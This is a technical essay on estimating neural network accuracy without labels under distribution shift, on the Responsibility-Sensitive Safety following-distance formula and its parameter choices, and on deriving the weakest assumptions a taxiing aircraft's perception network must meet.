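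- *Label shift.* Pedestrians are now in 90 percent of frames but look the same as before. The accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70, or 88 percent.
- *Covariate shift.* Upright shapes of every kind are more common, and each is as likely to be a pedestrian as before (75 percent). Frames without such a shape are free of pedestrians 87.5 percent of the time, also as before. The accuracy is 0.84 × 75 + 0.16 × 87.5, or 77 percent.

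The unlabelled frames fit both explanations equally well. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use the same pair of shifts in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* to illustrate a general result. No method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case unless we assume something about how the correct label depends on the input in the new data.

Importance weighting, a common technique, gives more weight to the labelled examples that resemble the new data. It assumes covariate shift, so in the new city it would return 77 percent whichever explanation was true. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have so far mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

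### Three views of the same object

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, dropped the assumption that new data resemble old data. They assumed instead that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the true label. On a car, the views might come from a camera, a radar and a lidar. If a pedestrian is present, independence means that the radar model is equally likely to miss her whether or not the camera model does. Models that err independently rarely make the same mistake, so how often they agree is evidence of how often they are right.

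The simplest version has two labels, Y = +1 for a pedestrian and Y = −1 for none, and three models with outputs *v₁*, *v₂* and *v₃*, each also +1 or −1. Each model errs equally often on both labels. The product *vᵢY* is +1 when model *i* is right and −1 when it is wrong, so a model with accuracy *pᵢ* has a mean product *aᵢ* = 2*pᵢ* − 1. We cannot compute this mean without the labels. But Y² is always 1, so *v₁v₂* equals (*v₁Y*)(*v₂Y*), and independence lets us multiply the means:

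E[v₁v₂] = a₁a₂

The left-hand side needs no labels. Three models make three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns, and the solution for model 1 is

a₁ = √(E[v₁v₂] × E[v₁v₃] / E[v₂v₃])

In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use these equations to estimate the accuracy of unreliable sources of training labels. Suppose the mean products are 0.72 for models 1 and 2, 0.64 for models 1 and 3, and 0.72 for models 2 and 3. Then *a₁* = √(0.72 × 0.64 / 0.72) = 0.8, and similarly *a₂* = 0.9 and *a₃* = 0.8, so the accuracies are 90, 95 and 90 percent. Accuracies of 10, 5 and 10 percent would produce the same products, so we also have to assume that the models do better than chance.

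Steinhardt and Liang's own method allows any number of classes, unequal error rates, and models that output scores instead of plain answers. The model must combine its views by addition, as when three neural networks each score every class and the system adds up the scores. The unknowns are the frequency π*ⱼ* of each class *j* and a table *Mᵥ* for each view, whose entry *Mᵥ*(*i*, *j*) is the average score for class *i* when the truth is class *j*. If *fᵥ*(*i*) is the score that view *v* gives to class *i* on one input, independence implies

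E[f₁(a) f₂(b) f₃(c)] = Σⱼ πⱼ M₁(a, j) M₂(b, j) M₃(c, j)

for every choice of classes *a*, *b* and *c*. Averages of products like these are called moments, and the method of moments consists of measuring them and solving for the unknowns. The tables and frequencies then give the average loss. Because the method uses only averages, it needs no formula for how the scores are distributed, and so it cannot go wrong by using a false one.

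Steinhardt and Liang prove that the number of unlabelled examples needed to estimate a model's error to within ε grows as 1/ε², just as it does with labels. The number also grows with the number of classes, roughly as the cube in practice, but does not depend on the number of pixels or parameters. The method works for any model, and the new data may be very different from the training data. But it needs many more examples when a class is rare or when classes receive nearly the same scores. It also has the same ambiguity about better-than-chance models. If the digits 0 and 1 swapped meanings, unlabelled pictures would not reveal it, so the method reports the lowest error over all ways of renaming the classes. This is the true error as long as the scores still match the right classes on average.

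They altered a standard set of handwritten digits so that the assumption would hold. They made each composite by interleaving three random pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 composites and tested it on 10,000 others, which they dimmed towards the edges by increasing amounts. The estimated error stayed close to the true one as the dimming increased. They also used the moments to retrain the model without new labels. On strongly dimmed digits, the retrained model did about as well as one trained with labels on the same kind of picture, but on slightly dimmed digits it did worse than the original model.

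These experiments confirm the algebra, but real sensors are not guaranteed to be independent. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their work and leave open whether somewhat dependent views would be enough. They describe the theorem as a contract. In the terms used earlier, A is "the three views are independent given the label" and G is "the estimated error is close to the true error".

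### Fog that fools all three models

If fog covers 10 percent of frames and makes all three models give the same wrong answer there, every pair agrees in those frames, so every product is 1. The mean product for models 1 and 2 rises from 0.72 to 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.748, and the mean for models 1 and 3 rises from 0.64 to 0.676.

| Model | Accuracy without fog, % | Estimate with fog, % | True accuracy with fog, % |
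|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 91.1 | 81 |
| 2 | 95 | 95.5 | 85.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 91.1 | 81 |

The estimates rise while the accuracies fall by about a tenth, and more data would not close the gap. Most of the gap comes from the models giving the same wrong answer in fog. If they guessed independently there, model 1 would have an accuracy of 86 percent and an estimate of 87.9 percent.

Three camera-based detectors could easily fail together in the same fog. Using different kinds of sensor reduces this problem, but measurements on real driving data show that much of it remains. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 53.6 percent of them and the lidar detector 39.8 percent. These figures include distant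 and partly hidden objects, and an object counts as found only if the predicted box overlaps it well enough. Both detectors missed the same 31.2 percent of objects, compared with the roughly 21 percent expected if their misses were independent.

The dependence persists among objects at similar distances, though distance may explain part of it, since far-off objects are hard for both sensors. Between 10 and 30 metres, 19.7 percent of objects were missed by both detectors, whereas independence implies about 13 percent. Steinhardt and Liang's method could handle dependence caused by distance alone, because it also works if the views are independent given a finer label, such as "pedestrian 20 metres away".

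The weather or the car itself can also cause shared errors. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same moment, which made safety violations much more frequent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. Gottschalk and colleagues report experimental evidence that using several neural networks doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

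### Confidence and agreement

Most later methods don't need three views. Many start from a classifier's confidence in each answer. If the classifier's average confidence on new pictures is 90 percent, the simplest estimate of its accuracy is also 90 percent, but neural networks are often overconfident.

Garg and colleagues correct for this with a threshold. If a model is right on 92 percent of its labelled pictures, they set the threshold so that the model's confidence is above it on 92 percent of those pictures. If its confidence is above the threshold on only 75 percent of the new pictures, they estimate an accuracy of 75 percent. This assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way on the new pictures as on the labelled ones, so if a model is confidently wrong in fog, the estimate will be too high. In their tests, the estimates were close for many kinds of shift, but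 were off by about 7 to 20 percentage points when the new pictures showed unfamiliar varieties of the known classes.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, built on the finding that accuracies on old and new data often fall on a straight line once transformed. Fitting that line takes labels from the new data. But when Baek and colleagues compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks, they found that agreement, the share of pictures on which two networks give the same answer, tends to follow nearly the same line. And measuring agreement takes no labels. For the rebuilt ImageNet set, the line fitted to agreement is

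Φ⁻¹(new) = 0.972 × Φ⁻¹(old) − 0.274

A network with 80 percent accuracy on the old pictures should therefore get 70.7 percent on the new ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7 percent.

A refined version of the method had an average error of about 2 points or less on most of the datasets where the pattern held. On tissue samples and wildlife photographs, where the pattern did not hold, the error was about 5 points, compared with about 12 for the confidence threshold. Engineers can check without labels whether the agreements fall on a line. Baek and colleagues observed that the accuracies fall on the same line, but only for neural networks, and they did not explain why. The fog in the example would break this relationship by raising agreement while accuracy fell.

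*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a distribution shift amplifies a model's biases, making the model's outputs a poor guide to its accuracy. The paper proposes a variant that combines these outputs with those of a large general-purpose model and measures how well the original model agrees with the combination. This method beat earlier ones on a range of datasets, but it can't detect a mistake that both models make.

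### Tests on driving perception

Detectors are harder to assess than classifiers because they can miss objects. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's performance from the candidate boxes it generates before it discards duplicates. Several confident candidates around one object raise the estimate, while an uncertain detection with candidates clustered tightly around it lowers it. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a lane detector trained in one setting, such as clear weather, performs in others. It uses a general description of the image as well as the detector's output, because an output with no lanes can be either correct or a complete miss.

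The table gives each estimate's typical error on a 100-point scale. This error is the root-mean-square error for vehicles and pedestrians and the mean absolute error for lanes, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| What the model detects | Average confidence | Confidence threshold | Method designed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 9.3 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Pedestrians | 6.0 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
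| Lanes | 13.0 | 18.3 | 11.7 |

The lane detector's true score in the new settings ranged from 37 to 63, so an error of almost 12 points on a typical clip is large. The threshold did worse than plain average confidence, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to tuning it too closely to familiar conditions. Their own method's error rose to about 19 points in car parks, where the lane detector scored lowest. The object-detection estimates also got worse as Yoo and colleagues corrupted the pictures more heavily. Engineers could use estimates like these to decide which recordings to examine first, but could hardly use them as evidence that a detector is safe.

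In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) alter each picture in several ways and measure how consistently a detector places its boxes. Their score agreed with label-based measures in over 90 percent of comparisons on two datasets, one of them recorded from a car. The method assumes that wrong detections change from one version of the picture to the next, but a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every version leaves no boxes to compare.

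*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method that uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference. Most of that method's estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and it worked better than average confidence when the detector's outputs shifted. But its reference is out of date if the mix of objects on the road has changed since training.

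### Checking the assumption

One way to handle dependent sensors is to model the dependence explicitly. Berk and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, showed on synthetic data that the reliability of overlapping sensors can be estimated from one another's outputs if the statistical model of their errors and dependencies is adequate. They said the main challenge is checking that model without correct answers. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried the approach on Waymo's public driving data. Their estimates were close but varied with the parameters they chose.

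Three models with two possible answers cannot expose their own dependence. In general there are seven unknowns, namely two error rates for each model and the frequency of pedestrians, and the outputs supply only seven independent quantities. So dependent models can still fit the equations perfectly. A fourth model makes a test possible, because independence and symmetric errors imply

E[v₁v₂v₃v₄] = E[v₁v₂] × E[v₃v₄]

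Suppose model 4 is 95 percent accurate in clear weather and is wrong in the fog, like the other three. The left-hand side is then 0.567 and the right-hand side 0.560, a difference that roughly 16,000 independent frames would be enough to detect. But the test does not show how the dependence affects accuracy. If the fog were replaced by very easy frames in which all four models were right, their outputs would look exactly the same (assuming pedestrians appear in half of those frames), but model 1's accuracy would be 91 percent instead of 81.

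Only labels can separate these two cases, but a few are enough. With 200 frames drawn at random, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 9.6 points, just enough to tell 81 percent from 91. Labelling frames on which the first three models agree is more efficient. If the models erred independently, with the accuracies estimated above, all three would be wrong in only one such frame in 2,200. In the fog example, all three are wrong in one in eight, so labelling 50 would reveal about six errors. At least one model must be wrong on any frame where the models disagree, but none of the foggy frames is among these.

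Labels can also improve the estimator itself. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes an estimator that adapts to a small batch of newly labelled data before predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. This works only if later recordings resemble the labelled batch.

The person who labels a foggy frame needs a better source than the image that the models got wrong, such as later frames taken from closer up. A small sample is also likely to miss rare causes of error. If the fog covered 0.2 percent of frames instead of 10 percent, engineers would have to label about 1,150 frames on which all the models agree for a 95 percent chance of including at least one foggy frame.

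## Safe following distance: assumptions written as a formula

Assumptions about other drivers can be much easier to state than assumptions about data. For example, "the car in front will not brake harder than 8 m/s²" contains one number, which an engineer, a regulator or a judge can dispute. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules built from such assumptions. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver assistance and self-driving systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

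The Mobileye researchers want a car never to be part of the cause of a crash, and to be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They don't promise that it will never crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a highway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep it off the road. Their aim is based on their reading of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm someone. Courts decide case by case what "reasonable" means, whereas RSS defines it with numbers that the researchers want regulators to set.

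They preferred a proof to a driving record because the record would require too much driving. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again from zero.

RSS has five rules. A car must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others have not given. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The first rule is the simplest to turn into mathematics.

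### Deriving the distance

Two cars drive in the same lane, the front car at speed *u* and the rear car, whose software has to keep the gap, at speed *v*. The front car suddenly brakes to a stop. The minimum gap is the shortest distance that prevents a collision in the worst case the assumptions allow. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

1. *Before the rear car reacts.* The reaction time ρ is the delay before the car starts to brake. In the worst case the car is accelerating at its maximum rate *a* throughout, so it covers *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ². With ρ = 0.5 s and *a* = 3 m/s², that is 10.4 m.
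2. *While the rear car brakes.* Its speed has risen to *v* + *a*ρ, or 21.5 m/s. A car that brakes at a constant rate needs its speed squared, divided by twice that rate, to stop. If the rear car can guarantee braking of *b* = 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m.
3. *While the front car brakes.* It also moves forward before it stops, which gives the rear car more room. If its strongest braking is *B* = 8 m/s², it covers *u*²/2*B*, or 25 m.

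The minimum gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, or zero if the result is negative:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

In the example this is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m, which the car covers in 2.2 seconds.

The first two terms contain the assumptions that the rear car reacts within ρ and can't accelerate faster than *a*. The third adds the assumption that its brakes, its tyres and the road together provide braking of at least *b*. Only the last term depends on another driver, and it assumes that the car in front won't brake harder than *B* or roll backwards. A cautious engineer therefore picks a low *b*, the least braking the rear car can count on, and a high *B*, the most braking to expect from the car in front.

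The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the maximum number of cars a lane could carry per hour if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption | Minimum gap, m | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 43 | 1,500 |
| The rear car does not accelerate before braking | 35 | 1,800 |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 | 1,350 |
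| The front car can brake at 12 m/s² | 51 | 1,270 |
| The rear car can guarantee only 3 m/s² | 62 | 1,070 |
| The rear car takes 1 second to react | 63 | 1,060 |
| The front car can stop instantly | 68 | 980 |

The safe following distance here depends more on the rear car's brakes and reaction time than on what the driver in front does. Even if the front car stops instantly, the distance increases by only 25 m, while losing a quarter of the rear car's guaranteed braking increases it by 19 m.

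### From a distance to a proof

When the gap becomes too short, RSS allows the car to keep accelerating at up to *a* during the reaction time, then requires it to brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that the car never hits the one in front is by induction. Each dangerous period begins when the gap is still just sufficient, so the prescribed braking prevents a collision during that period, and the next period begins in the same way. The software doesn't have to predict what the other driver will do.

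*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the argument, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof shows that, within a stated model of their motion, cars following the rule in one direction of travel do not collide.

This kind of proof is useful for learned systems because it treats the planner as a black box. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) examines a design in which an unverified planner drives as long as the gap exceeds the minimum. When the gap gets too short, a switch gives control to a simple controller that brakes as prescribed, then returns control to the planner once the gap is comfortably large. The guarantee about the car in front would hold for a neural network planner of any design, even one that turns badly at junctions.

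The 2017 proof also assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's strongest braking. The paper mentions this in passing but leaves it out of the formal statement. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that the formula can fail otherwise. Suppose the rear car guarantees braking of 8 m/s² and the front car can manage only 4 m/s². The rear car would then travel about 11 m less before stopping, so the formula returns a minimum gap of zero and allows the cars to drive bumper to bumper. But in the half-second before it brakes, the rear car speeds up while the front car slows down. It would gain 2.4 m on the front car before its stronger braking brought their speeds level, so the cars would collide. The 2019 paper added a second formula for such cases.

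### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to state

In April 2022 IEEE, an engineering society that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846, which lists what a safety model for an automated driving system must assume about other road users. Its working group identified which properties of each kind of road user's motion affect safety in common driving scenarios. For a car following another, for example, the only entry is the leading vehicle's strongest braking, according to an overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022). If there is also a vehicle behind, the list adds how fast that vehicle might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how long its driver might take to react. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the entries include top speed and reaction time.

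The developer has to set a limit for each entry, and the limit should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. The standard defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but it gives neither a minimum rate nor values for the limits. This leaves developers a wide range to choose from. In a literature review that accompanies the standard, maximum pedestrian speeds range from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, which is about as fast as any human has ever sprinted. A developer who used the higher figure as the limit would have to make the car drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

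Regulators have set a few of these limits. IEEE quotes a German rule that allows an automated car to assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, using this limit would lengthen the gap from 43 m to 48 m.

IEEE's later *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes how to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes and validate them. IEEE's working group has also completed an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025. The standard still does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and the group states that following it does not guarantee a safe system. The standard is useful because it makes developers write down the kind of assumption that Uber left out of its test limits, but it does not ensure that the assumption is a good one.

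### Choosing values

Intel, which had bought Mobileye, explains its suggested starting values in *Parameter Discussion*, the notes to a free RSS software library. The car's own reaction time is 1 second, its maximum acceleration 3.5 m/s², its guaranteed braking 4 m/s² and the front car's strongest braking 8 m/s². The two braking figures come from a rule of thumb used in German driving schools. Intel acknowledges that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and that it may be impossible to keep drivers from braking as hard as their cars can.

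The same notes compare the formula with a German habit of leaving a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is 25 m at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, the formula requires 40 m at that speed even if the rear car never accelerates, and about 80 m if it might accelerate at 4 m/s².

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) instead sets the guaranteed braking at 6 m/s² so that the formula roughly matches the following distance customary in Germany. At 100 km/h this gives a gap of 48 m, compared with 88 m if Intel's 4 m/s² is used and everything else is unchanged. Matching custom makes the formula acceptable to other drivers, but if a car isn't guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road, the formula doesn't prove that 48 m is safe.

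The same pressure affects the values for sideways movement. If two cars 2 m wide are each centred in a lane 3 m wide, each has half a metre between its side and the lane line. RSS assumes that a neighbouring car might drift towards the line throughout its driver's 2-second reaction time before correcting. Intel worked backwards from the half metre to a maximum sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², because with a higher value two cars couldn't pass each other in adjacent lanes. The study that used the German habit allowed 1.5 m/s². Intel's figure therefore reflects how other drivers must behave for the car to be useful, which may differ from how they actually behave.

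### Comparing the values with recorded traffic

Human drivers often leave shorter gaps than such rules require. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) checked recordings from six US cities against the three-second rule, a common American recommendation. Just over half of the drivers kept to it throughout. About a fifth averaged less than 2.25 seconds, which is three quarters of the recommended gap and close to the 2.2 seconds in the worked example. The true share of close followers is probably higher, because drivers with nobody in front counted as obeying the rule.

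Keeping the full distance also encourages other drivers to move into the gap. In some of the recorded lane changes in *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022), the gap was shorter than the RSS distance for about the first two seconds and then recovered.

Hard braking is more difficult to measure than distance. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, counted road users whose recorded acceleration or braking exceeded 6 m/s². The share was about 12 percent in one dataset recorded by cars, 10 percent in a second and 1 percent in a third. In a dataset filmed by drones it was zero to two decimal places. The second dataset also contained cars moving at almost 100 m/s, so much of the apparent hard braking is probably measurement noise. Taking *B* from the noisiest recordings would make a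 self-driving car very cautious. An engineer using the drone footage might conclude that nobody brakes hard, but the drones recorded only 66 hours of traffic, which is very little for finding a rare emergency stop.

*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to fit all the values at once to ordinary driving in Los Angeles, without needing many crashes or near-crashes. *SafeCast* (2025), a model for predicting traffic, estimates the braking and acceleration limits of nearby road users from their recent movements. This makes the formula less conservative, but a few seconds of gentle driving are weak evidence of how hard a driver will brake when a child runs into the road. It also replaces RSS's fixed numbers, which a regulator could inspect, with learned estimates.

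### The cost in traffic flow

Mobileye's researchers always presented the values as a compromise. If *B* were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle in front as stationary, which they say would make normal traffic impossible. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly argues that a car expecting everyone to brake like a race car would be safe but not very useful. Based on the flow figures in the table, lowering the guaranteed braking from 4 m/s² to 3 m/s² reduces a lane's capacity by more than a quarter if all cars follow the rule.

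Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested how RSS affects both efficiency and safety, using 6,146 recorded episodes of car-following on freeways in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. They added RSS to two standard controllers and compared the results with the human drivers. They found RSS overly conservative in normal traffic, but it made at least 80 percent of the near-crashes less severe. They then changed the formula to use the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier instead of the maximum possible, and added a small gap for stopped cars. Average speeds rose and gaps shrank. In most of the near-crashes, the shortest time to collision rose from about 1.6 seconds to between 3.4 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the controller.

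In the worked example, the first of these changes would shorten the gap of a steadily cruising car from 43 m to 35 m, before the allowance for standing cars. Intel considered a similar shortcut for its library but rejected it, partly because the software would have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as the car picking up speed on a slope. The Shanghai results suggest that the shortcut works well in ordinary freeway traffic, but 223 near-crashes are too few to show how often the extra assumption fails.

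### Ice, hills and wrong measurements

Koopman and colleagues wrote the most detailed criticism of the formula as part of a project to validate and improve RSS. Intel funded the work and employed one of the three authors. The criticism's main point is that *b* and *B* can vary for the same car. Braking depends on the friction between the tyres and the patch of road under them. A 10 percent downhill slope reduces braking by about 1 m/s². If the rear car is on that slope and the front car is already on level ground, the example's 4 m/s² becomes 3 and the safe distance grows from 43 m to 62 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning. Brakes fade when they overheat, and the driver in front may have fitted better tyres.

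The two cars can also meet different road conditions at the same moment. If the front car brakes on cleared road while the rear car slides on ice, the required gap at 25 m/s is about 700 m, compared with about 40 m on a good surface. Assuming this worst case in all conditions would mean leaving about 700 m even on a dry summer day.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small pieces, each with its own limits on friction, slope and braking. Engineers can prove the safe following distance for each piece, and the car switches between pieces as conditions change. Near freezing, for example, it would use the values for icy patches before it had detected any ice. They admit that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it separates safety within a piece, which engineers can prove, from whether the car has chosen the right piece,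 which they can only estimate. That makes the remaining risk easier to find, but choosing the right piece now depends on a runtime monitor that can recognise black ice.

Measurement errors cause similar problems. If the car overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s in the worked example, the formula returns a gap that is 5 m too short. Engineers can use the same calculation to set a requirement for the perception system, which must measure that speed to within 0.4 m/s to keep the gap error below 1 m. Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of bad readings is always possible, and that a braking car has no time to average them out.

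The formula gives no protection if perception misses the car in front. Mobileye accepts this and sets separate targets for driving decisions and perception. The target is "zero events" for driving decisions and a measured failure rate for perception, where it is usually clear afterwards whether the system made a mistake. To keep that rate low, Mobileye runs a camera system alongside a separate lidar and radar system. It estimates the probability that both miss an object by multiplying their individual probabilities of missing it. This is valid only if the two systems fail independently, and the research detectors that Cao and colleagues tested did not.

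### Being blameless and avoiding the crash

A car can follow RSS perfectly and still crash. Suppose it stays exactly 43 m behind another car, which then brakes at 12 m/s², as a good modern car can. If everything else is also at its worst, the rear car hits the front car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The rear car responded properly by the rules, but the assumption about *B* was false.

Part of this gap comes from the proof itself. RSS applies its rules to the car and one other vehicle at a time, which keeps the calculation fast. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that they could not require a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind, because it might also have to brake for the car ahead. So the longitudinal rule makes the driver behind responsible for keeping back, and a car that brakes hard to restore a safe distance from the car ahead may be hit from behind without being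 at fault.

RSS partly addresses this, since its fifth rule requires the car to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault if it can do so without causing another. Other designs add a margin for human error. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) mentions one in which the car keeps an extra gap and prepares for moderate braking. It also mentions an extension of RSS that may make cars too cautious.

The choice of driver model can also affect who is judged responsible for a conflict. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) checks each simulated conflict against three models of a competent driver, one of them RSS. Its main reference is a different model, in which braking increases gradually with the danger. This is closer to how people drive than RSS's sharp division between safe and dangerous.

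Mobileye no longer relies on blamelessness alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements. The whole system must fail no more often than human drivers do, and it must avoid unreasonable risks, with the provider disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement covers a car that is rarely at fault but often in crashes. The second keeps the central idea of RSS, but the company now decides and discloses what is reasonable, whereas in 2017 its researchers wanted regulators to determine the values.

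### RSS on the road in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye is the main user of RSS. Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* describes Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van, which uses Mobileye's RSS-based driving policy. Uber announced it would use the vans in Los Angeles from 2026, and Lyft was to start in Dallas the same year. In September, Mobileye (2026) reported that its self-driving system accounted for more than 60 percent of the valid permits for testing Level 4 vehicles in Germany. These figures show that developers have adopted the system, but not how often the assumptions hold.

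Others use the formula without the Mobileye system. A Chinese industry standard from 2019 takes its definitions of minimum distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that run some of their computing on remote machines. Any network delay adds to the reaction time, and in the paper's worked example each extra tenth of a second lengthens the minimum gap by almost 4 m.

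## An aircraft steered by camera: working out what the network must get right

RSS sets limits on a planner without examining how the planner works. Perception is harder to specify, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what a taxiway looks like. Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental neural network for keeping aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, has this problem. It takes a colour image from a camera on the aircraft and outputs two numbers: the distance from the centre line in metres, and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line in degrees. A controller uses these numbers to steer the aircraft, and the network then receives an image from the new position.

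In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) asked what the network would have to get right, rather than whether it is correct. They started from the controller, the aircraft's dynamics (how it moves in response to commands) and two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

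The method is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, which divides a system into parts and proves a claim about each. Here one part is the controller and the aircraft, and the other is the camera and the network. If the aircraft is safe whenever the network's outputs meet condition A, and the outputs do meet A, then the whole system is safe. The weakest assumption is the least demanding A that guarantees safety. A network meets it if and only if the aircraft is safe with that network, so any stricter condition would reject some safe networks.

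### A taxiway three squares wide

Suppose a taxiway is three squares wide and the aircraft starts in the centre square. At each step, the network reports the aircraft's position as "left", "centre" or "right". If it reports "left", the controller moves the aircraft one square to the right. If it reports "right", the controller moves the aircraft one square to the left, and if it reports "centre", the aircraft stays in its square.

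1. *Check the controller with a perfect network.* If every report is true, the aircraft stays in the centre. If it left the taxiway even with true reports, engineers would have to fix the controller first.
2. *Allow any report in any square.* This gives nine combinations of true square and report. Two of them take the aircraft off the taxiway: "right" when it is in the left square, and "left" when it is in the right square.
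3. *Work backwards from each failure.* The movement follows automatically from the command, and the command from the report. The report was therefore the last chance to prevent the failure, so the method forbids that report in that square.
4. *Allow everything else.* The other seven combinations make up the weakest assumption.

This condition is very different from a low test error. A network that always outputs "centre" meets the condition. So does one that outputs "left" from the centre square and "centre" from then on, even though every output is wrong. A network that is right 99.9 percent of the time fails the condition if its rare mistakes confuse left with right.

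The condition also depends on the aircraft's dynamics. Suppose the aircraft carries out each command one step late, and the network wrongly reports "right" twice in a row from the centre square. The rule permits both reports, since the aircraft is still in the centre when the network makes the second report. But the aircraft then moves to the left square with another left command pending, and it leaves the taxiway whatever the network reports next.

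### The conditions for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a similar grid, with three ranges of offset (divided about 2.7 metres either side of the centre line) and three ranges of heading (divided at about 11.7 degrees). TaxiNet's output then has nine possible values, and the controller turns each into a command to go left, right or straight on. With a perfect network, the modelled aircraft always met both requirements.

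Without that assumption, the accuracy the network needs depends on the aircraft's position and heading. If the aircraft is in the centre of the taxiway and pointing straight ahead, it is safe for one step whatever the network outputs. If it is on the right and pointing right, only a left turn keeps it safe, and three of the nine outputs produce a left turn. The network can then be wrong by one range about the offset or the heading, but not both.

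Engineers can check a network against these rules one labelled image at a time. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that obeys all of the rules keeps the modelled aircraft safe. Proving that a real network obeys them for every possible image is infeasible, so engineers have to test a sample of images, with the usual limits of a test set. The rules still improve the test, because engineers then count only the mistakes that matter for safety. The team's industrial partner was using the rules to work out requirements for the network.

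The method also works with finer grids. When the offset was divided into 101 ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and a laptop took 82 seconds to derive a condition with 301 states.

### A check that runs while the aircraft taxis

These rules refer to the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft needs the network to estimate. The team therefore derived a second condition for use in operation that refers only to the sequence of network outputs. In the invented grid, this condition would forbid any report that makes the running totals of "left" and "right" reports differ by two. A runtime monitor can check the condition and stop the aircraft before it acts on a forbidden report.

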